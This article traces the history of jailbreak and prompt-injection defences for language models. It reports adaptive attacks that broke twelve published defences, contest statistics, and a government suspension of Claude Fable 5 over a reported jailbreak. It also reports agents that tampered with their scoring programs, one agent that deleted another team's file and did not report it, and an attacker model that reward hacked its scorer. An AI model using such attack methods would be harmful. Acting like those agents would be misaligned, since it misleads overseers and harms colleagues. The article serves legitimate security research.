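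In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. If a is the chatbot's internal activity at a token, written as a list of numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b)

where w and b are learned and σ converts a number to a probability. Zou and colleagues had monitored Llama 3's activity for signs of harm in 2024, and the cost shows why a company would like the idea. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on one of Google's open models needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

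Training the probe was difficult because two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph before only one turns to weapons. If the probe has to predict the final label from the first word, it learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens and gave most weight in the loss to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This way, the harmless opening has little effect on training, but confident false alarms are still penalised heavily.

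The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the older design, and the last column gives the share of ordinary traffic refused.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Cost | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

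The cost saving is large, and the company can easily verify it internally. The robustness figures are less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with nearly 19 expected at the old rate. This is good evidence that the newer designs are better than the old one, though the questions and bounties also changed between tests. There is only weak evidence that the last design is better than the two before it.

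No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty for the two-stage system had also turned up none, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some with a great deal of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. It ran the classifiers in the background and counted what they would have blocked. The rate was 0.05%, or 500 conversations in a million, compared with 3,800 in a million for the early 2025 version.

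### OpenAI's ranked instructions and longer reasoning

OpenAI's published work focused on changing the model itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Prompt injection works because the model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and any text from third parties as one stream of tokens, and may follow any of them. The paper proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

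Operating systems and databases have dealt with similar attacks by keeping commands apart from data. The comparison is limited because a processor enforces privileges absolutely, while a language model has only learned a tendency to respect them. The first version of the instruction hierarchy had three levels, and Wallace's group trained GPT-3.5 to follow it using artificial examples of conflicting instructions. By 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, named five levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes the underlying weakness as present almost everywhere companies use language models.

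In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the company's written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. In principle this addresses mismatched generalization, because a model that works out whether a rule applies does not need to have seen the same kind of request in training. A follow-up, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), traces some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model, meaning the model before this training.

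A month later, OpenAI reported that longer reasoning can help models resist attacks they have not been specially trained to resist. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before they answered. Wojciech Zaremba had co-written the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples. As the amount of reasoning grew, the success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero. Very little in ten years of work on images had improved robustness so easily. The group also reported important cases in which more reasoning did not help.

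Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could happen because each step is another chance to reveal something forbidden. If that chance is 1% per step, it rises to about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from users, but Wu and Xiang warned that attackers may still be able to extract it, or to exploit models that use tools while they reason.

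*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models on another problem, adversarial images. In one experiment, Claude classified images using descriptions written by a second, easily fooled model. Extra reasoning did not make Claude more robust, probably because the attack had already corrupted the descriptions and reasoning could not recover the lost information. On attacked images, smaller models with adversarial training did better than the leading models with long reasoning.

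### Researchers move into the companies

Some people who had attacked chatbots from outside now helped run or advise the companies that made them. OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August 2024 that Zico Kolter had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and cited his team's 2023 work on bypassing safeguards as one of his qualifications. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that Kolter would chair the committee, that chief executive Sam Altman would leave it, and that the committee could now delay a model's launch until it was satisfied about safety. Kolter was still chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had written about worst-case failures in 2018, to the committee.

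Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he had managed to publish at DeepMind in recent years only by forcing his way through the approval process. He blamed the company's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default. He had thought about starting a non-profit, for which he had potential funders, and briefly about taking a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of a leading model before its release.

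Carlini had committed to only a year at Anthropic, but he was still there in 2026, when Willison noted reports that he was one of three employees meeting officials at the US Commerce Department. *Nicholas Carlini*, his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists the subjects he mentors. They include scheming and deception, which are failures of a model's own aims and can occur without an outside attacker.

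Javier Rando's *CV* lists contract work for OpenAI's network of outside testers from January 2024. According to his home page, he interned with Meta's safety team in summer 2024 and is a safety researcher at Anthropic who is finishing a doctorate in Zurich.

Carlini and Milad Nasr were at Google DeepMind during the attacks of 2023. Meta released Llama Guard with its weights, which let Kolter's group attack it directly. Anthropic has not published the weights of its own classifiers, so outsiders can't repeat that test on them.

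### Gray Swan, from jailbreak contests to cheating agents

Some of the researchers behind the 2023 attack started a company called Gray Swan. *Systems online* (2024) announced its public launch on 16 July. Its leaders included two professors at Carnegie Mellon and two founders of the Center for AI Safety. Its two products were Shade, an automatic testing tool, and Cygnet, the chatbot with circuit breakers. Nine days later, according to the company's *Latest News*, Gray Swan released a free, simplified version of GCG. In August it announced a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in prizes.

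The championship was the start of the Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive and another author of the 2023 attack, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that contestants in the first contest broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

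Fredrikson said that companies have since made their models much more robust, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. The contests have also moved from chatbots to agents. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest competition so far, on prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI.

Unlike a fixed benchmark, a contest gives companies thousands of people who adapt their attacks to each model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that about 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a November 2026 contest. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and only about a quarter of the participants had any success. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Even at a rate this low, a persistent attacker can have a good chance of success. If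 a thousand attempts each had an independent 0.3% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 95%, although real attempts are not independent.

The tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks descend directly from the 2023 work and measure how well safeguards resist requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks that nobody has tampered with. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent might interfere with the program that scores it, or cross a boundary to finish the job. In one, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

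This kind of cheating is the reward hacking that Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and it can happen without a malicious user. A company that began by looking for inputs that defeat refusal training now also measures what agents do when no one is attacking them, which is closer to alignment researchers' original concern.

### Access, secrecy and commercial interest

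Company research has advantages over academic research. An academic group can't measure how often a classifier would interrupt real conversations over a month, or read a closed model's internal activity. Few could pay skilled attackers for thousands of hours of work. Company researchers can also change a product before its release, which was Carlini's main reason for moving. Anthropic has also published results that reflect badly on its own systems, including the many-shot attack on Claude 2 and the four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers.

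But outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers to protect them, although they described the design to the people attacking it. The 2019 guidelines for image defences had allowed much less secrecy. A company protecting a live product against weapons requests has a stronger reason for secrecy than a university group with a classifier for small images, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a defence is sound or works only because its details are hidden. Li and colleagues' 2024 test of Cygnet had shown that an outside check can differ greatly from the maker's own figures.

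Gray Swan keeps its test questions private because published test sets lose their value when they leak into the training data of future models, but it makes the data behind its charts freely available. It also runs private contests under nondisclosure agreements, sometimes on models without their safeguards. Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company raised $40 million in May 2026 and uses attacks from its contests to train the security products it sells. *JailbreakBench*, by contrast, had published its attack prompts for anyone to use.

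Gray Swan's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models it also ranks. Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, whose model came first in the cheating test. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the results, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. It also keeps models anonymous in its contests, which makes it harder for participants to favour one company. But other researchers cannot check the results by running the cheating test themselves, because they do not have the questions.

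In autumn 2026, critics raised similar doubts about outside evaluators in general, as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their use of them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about the field's science and independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's arrangements would amount to meaningful oversight. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. He objected that the rules do not cover an evaluator's recent employment by the company under test or any pending job offer. He also argued that they cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model after a harsh report.

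Carlini had weighed some of these risks when he moved. He wrote that Anthropic shared his view that safety research should be published and not be a competitive advantage. But he also advised, "Never trust a company completely," and admitted that he had received special assurances and did not know whether others would get them.

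## 2025 and 2026: Adaptive attacks and the question of progress

By 2025, companies and academics were reporting low attack success rates for their newest defences. Researchers disagreed about how to interpret these rates, since a low rate may mean that a defence works or only that nobody has attacked it properly.

### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported breaking twelve recent language model defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Its team of fourteen included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly broken thirteen image defences in 2020. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had also worked together on the June 2023 study of adversarial alignment.

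They complained that testing had gone backwards since 2020, when adaptive attacks on image defences were routine. Researchers defending language models mostly reused a published list of jailbreaks, or ran a general method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

The group chose defences that covered a wide range of techniques rather than sampling at random, so the results do not show what share of all defences would fail. Three of the chosen defences added text to the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four were filters, and two relied on something the attacker was assumed not to know. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection.

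All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. The group ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, as GCG does. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. In the third, a search program had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, and in the fourth, people wrote the attacks. For each defence, the group picked the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work. They allowed a lot of computing power because they did not consider a defence secure if an attacker could beat it with a day's use of ordinary hardware.

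Attacks on circuit breakers had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average in the developers' tests, but the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions hidden in outside material, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, had missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time.

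They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles messages, travel plans and office work while a third party tries to redirect it. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the search program on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini |
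|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defenses are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, they probably came from instructions hidden in the untrusted text.

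The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search program beat the undefended model three times in four. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a success rate of 0% and might have credited the defence. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search program still succeeded 71% of the time. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

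Nasr and colleagues concluded that the prompt-based defences added no robustness. In their own results for GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the search program's success rate from 75% to 47%. They predicted that a larger budget would close the gap but did not show this.

In one case, information about the defence clearly helped the attack. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without any such information and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details.

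Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks is misleading because developers can train the defence on the same or similar attacks, while a real attacker looks for one that isn't on the list. If a filter blocks 99 of the 100 attacks on a list, its measured failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who learns which one gets through will use it every time. Nasr and colleagues wrote that defences with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

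They left out one family of defences because their attacks could not have worked against it in most of the test cases. With these defences, the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material cannot add new actions. This suits only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before it can decide what to do. For the tasks it suits, the approach follows Carlini's 2023 advice to avoid problems that require a model to withstand every input.

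### People against a search program

For the human test, the group ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants wrote text for an AgentDojo agent to encounter as it worked, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

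People and the search program both attempted the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a defence and a model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

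Against image classifiers, by contrast, a short program that followed the gradient found better attacks than any person could, so a researcher could test most defences by writing and running some code. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing a language model is more like ordinary computer security, where experts build an attack for each target. This makes testing slower, more expensive, and harder for a small university group to do well.

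### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Carlini and Tramèr, with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang, had already made a more general complaint in a position paper first posted in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The version published at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is called *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title is stronger than the paper's argument, which is that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

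They compared jailbreaks with the standard image problem, in which an attacker makes small changes to pixels. The changes must be small because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct label and the classifier has made no mistake. A chatbot's forbidden replies are wrong whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type.

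Without limits on the attacker, it is hard to say what counts as an attack. A user could paste in a harmful text and ask the chatbot to repeat it, which would produce harmful output but reveal no weakness. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model, since he does not care if it gets worse at everything else. Retraining would not count as an attack on an image classifier, because anyone can ruin a classifier that way.

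The image problem is also easier to work on because attackers and defenders can use the gradient to find strong attacks directly. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Rando and colleagues describe the search among tokens for attacks on chatbots as close to random. They see little hope of a provable defence while harm has no formal definition and the attacker has no limits.

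Evaluating an image defence takes only a set of labelled pictures, but people without expert knowledge cannot tell whether a chatbot's bomb instructions would work. When a language model judges the replies and the defence filters them with a similar model, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies, so the defence may get an almost perfect score. Chatbot companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test a month later.

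Prompt injection shares most of these difficulties, but success is often easier to define because a tester can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. This is one reason the AgentDojo results are easier to interpret than many jailbreak scores.

### Objections and a proposal

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Everyone knew that small pixel changes were artificial. Researchers could have set up a similar exercise for chatbots, such as by limiting attacks to a fixed number of words before the request, but most chose to study attackers without limits. This objection explains why progress is hard to see, but it does not make it easier to measure.

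Others think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to output "cat" for cats and for nothing else. This idea underlies methods that look for signs of harm inside the model, such as circuit breakers. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless parts, and that detectors of adversarial images also looked promising until someone attacked them properly. The later result against circuit breakers supports their view.

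A third objection is that companies do not need a perfect model if several layers of safeguards make failure unlikely enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot test a system whose parts are secret, and that apparent safety may come from obscurity. Participants in Anthropic's bounties for its Constitutional Classifiers knew the design, which only partly addresses these concerns.

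The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this is probably true in general, but argue that the improvement is in average cases and that the worst case has barely changed.

They propose that every paper should state which of two purposes it serves. The first is to demonstrate a security problem in a real system, which is useful even with a vague definition of harm, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. The second is to advance scientific understanding, and here the problem should be narrow and formal enough for others to measure whether they have done better. By this division, the suffix attack on ChatGPT in July 2023 was a security demonstration, and the puzzles with known solutions that Carlini's group had set a month earlier were scientific work.

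Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defining the problem of small pixel changes clearly has not solved it. But because everyone used the same images and the same limit on pixel changes, the CIFAR-10 ranking shows how far robustness has risen. Nobody can measure progress against jailbreaks in a comparable way.

### Expert hours and dollars

The best evidence of progress comes from measuring how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems with their developers' cooperation. It published its first overview of the results on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

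The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, but more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one, which required a new attack. The institute attributes the increase to faster repair of known jailbreaks and extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules and Anthropic's classifiers.

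Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the institute did not name them. The first test would presumably have taken longer if the expert had not known of the public weakness. Biological weapons are also among the subjects that companies defend most heavily. The institute found much less progress on other kinds of request and on models with public weights, where anyone can easily remove the refusals and switch off the filters.

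It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the same results as "huge strides" but acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable.

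More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

In July 2026 FAR AI, the non-profit that had warned about vulnerable helper models in 2023, used a program to combine publicly known jailbreak techniques and a few of its own into about 1,500 attacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR AI's tools.

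| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; above $14,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | none found; above $14,000 |

Grok's figure for hacking alone was $24. The two weaker models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks between them. All the weaknesses were of known types that other companies already defended against. The gap between the models is therefore evidence that defences can work, at least against known techniques, and that some companies had not put them in place.

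The result for the two stronger models is harder to interpret. Adam Gleave of FAR AI said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, because its attacks did not adapt to the model's refusals. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that a model is secure, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues had given, although failing it is strong evidence that a model is insecure. FAR AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), likewise says that even a model that meets its minimum standard may not be secure. FAR AI also found that an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models.

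### Low averages and repeated attempts

A falling average and a persistent worst case can both be real. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails. But the probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

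| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Suppose a company improves its safeguards so that the success rate per attempt drops from 10% to 0.1%. An attacker who tries once is a hundred times less likely to succeed. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from near certainty to 63%, and over 10,000 it remains nearly certain. To reduce the chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the company would have to bring the rate per attempt down to about 0.001%.

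Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats a method that the model always resists does no better on the thousandth attempt than on the first, while one who learns from each failure improves his chances. An average success rate of 0.1% could also mean either that every attack works one time in a thousand or that one attack always works and 999 never do. Only in the second case is there a dependable jailbreak that people can share.

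In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, at most 2.4% of the texts submitted against MELON worked, with the rate varying by model, but that still produced 69 successful attacks. In Gray Swan's much larger contest of November 2026, a 2.8% success rate produced 157,308 successful messages.

Gray Swan also publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. A universal jailbreak is still the greater danger, because one successful attempt provides far less help than building a weapon requires.

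Companies can also limit the number of attempts, watch for repeated attacks, suspend accounts and repair a weakness once someone has used it. They can't do any of this with a model that people run on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are worthwhile even if they eventually fail, because they delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare.

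Whether the field has made progress therefore depends on its goal. The measurements of 2025 and 2026 show real gains at some companies in making misuse slower and more expensive. But if the goal was a model that no input can break, they support Rando and colleagues, since the institute broke everything it tested and FAR AI's tests could not rule out a stronger attack.

### AI systems that look for attacks

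Calculations of this kind matter more now that a program can make the attempts. When the search program of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts without a defence and 14 to 46 with one. Their other automated attacker, the language model trained by reinforcement learning, started badly against most defences but improved after a few rounds without a person telling it what to try next.

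Automation has also made large tests routine. In 2023 Liu and colleagues still judged every reply by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four kinds of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. In its open-source toolkit, one language model attacks another and the software scores the replies. Such tools can help companies find weaknesses before they release a model, but attackers can also use them after the release.

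Attackers may not need to work on the model they want to break. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. The episode's summary gives no success rates. GCG suffixes had mostly failed to transfer to commercial models in the agent tests of June 2026, so other kinds of attack may transfer better.

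A 2025 comparison on 29 shared scenarios showed that human attackers are still needed alongside automated ones. But the search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model might do better.

People also need to check the results, because an automated attacker learns to get a high score, which does not always mean breaking the defence. In one case of reward hacking, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo the phrase but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked by hand that their successful attacks had not merely exploited the scoring.

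## June to December 2026: A reported jailbreak and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Until June 2026, disagreements about what counts as a serious jailbreak mattered mainly to researchers and company safety teams. Then a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict two commercial models, and their developer, Anthropic, took both offline worldwide. Most users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic and the government agreed that the method worked but disagreed about how dangerous it was, and they had no common scale for judging the danger.

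### 9 to 12 June: Launch, report and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

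Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In automated tests reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested.

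Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5. Its researchers found a way to obtain security information that the safeguards should have withheld, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

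Amazon may have run the test partly at the government's prompting. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model, as Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*.

On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access within the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable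 way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI companies.

### What Anthropic and the government said

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. After reviewing a demonstration of the method, the company wrote that the jailbreak exposed a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company at present. It had planned to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful attacks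 by monitoring. If one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, the company wrote, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. That weekend the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had only 90 minutes, and no earlier warning that the government saw a national security threat. These accounts conflict about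 how much notice Anthropic had, and none of them shows how dangerous the jailbreak was.

One official told Axios that the order applied only to Anthropic because no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker model because it gives access to greater capabilities. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

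The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order.

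In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said letters of this kind did not need formal approval from other departments. In his reported answers, he did not say what the assessors had found about Fable 5.

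Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

### 15 June to 1 July: Talks and return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June without reaching an agreement. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, the Commerce Department was willing to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic resolved the concerns about the jailbreak, but the two sides still disagreed about whether those concerns were valid. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June,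 and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the case for the suspension must have depended on how much harm even a small gap could do.

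Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He said publicly that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In export control, diversion means technology reaching people who should not have it.

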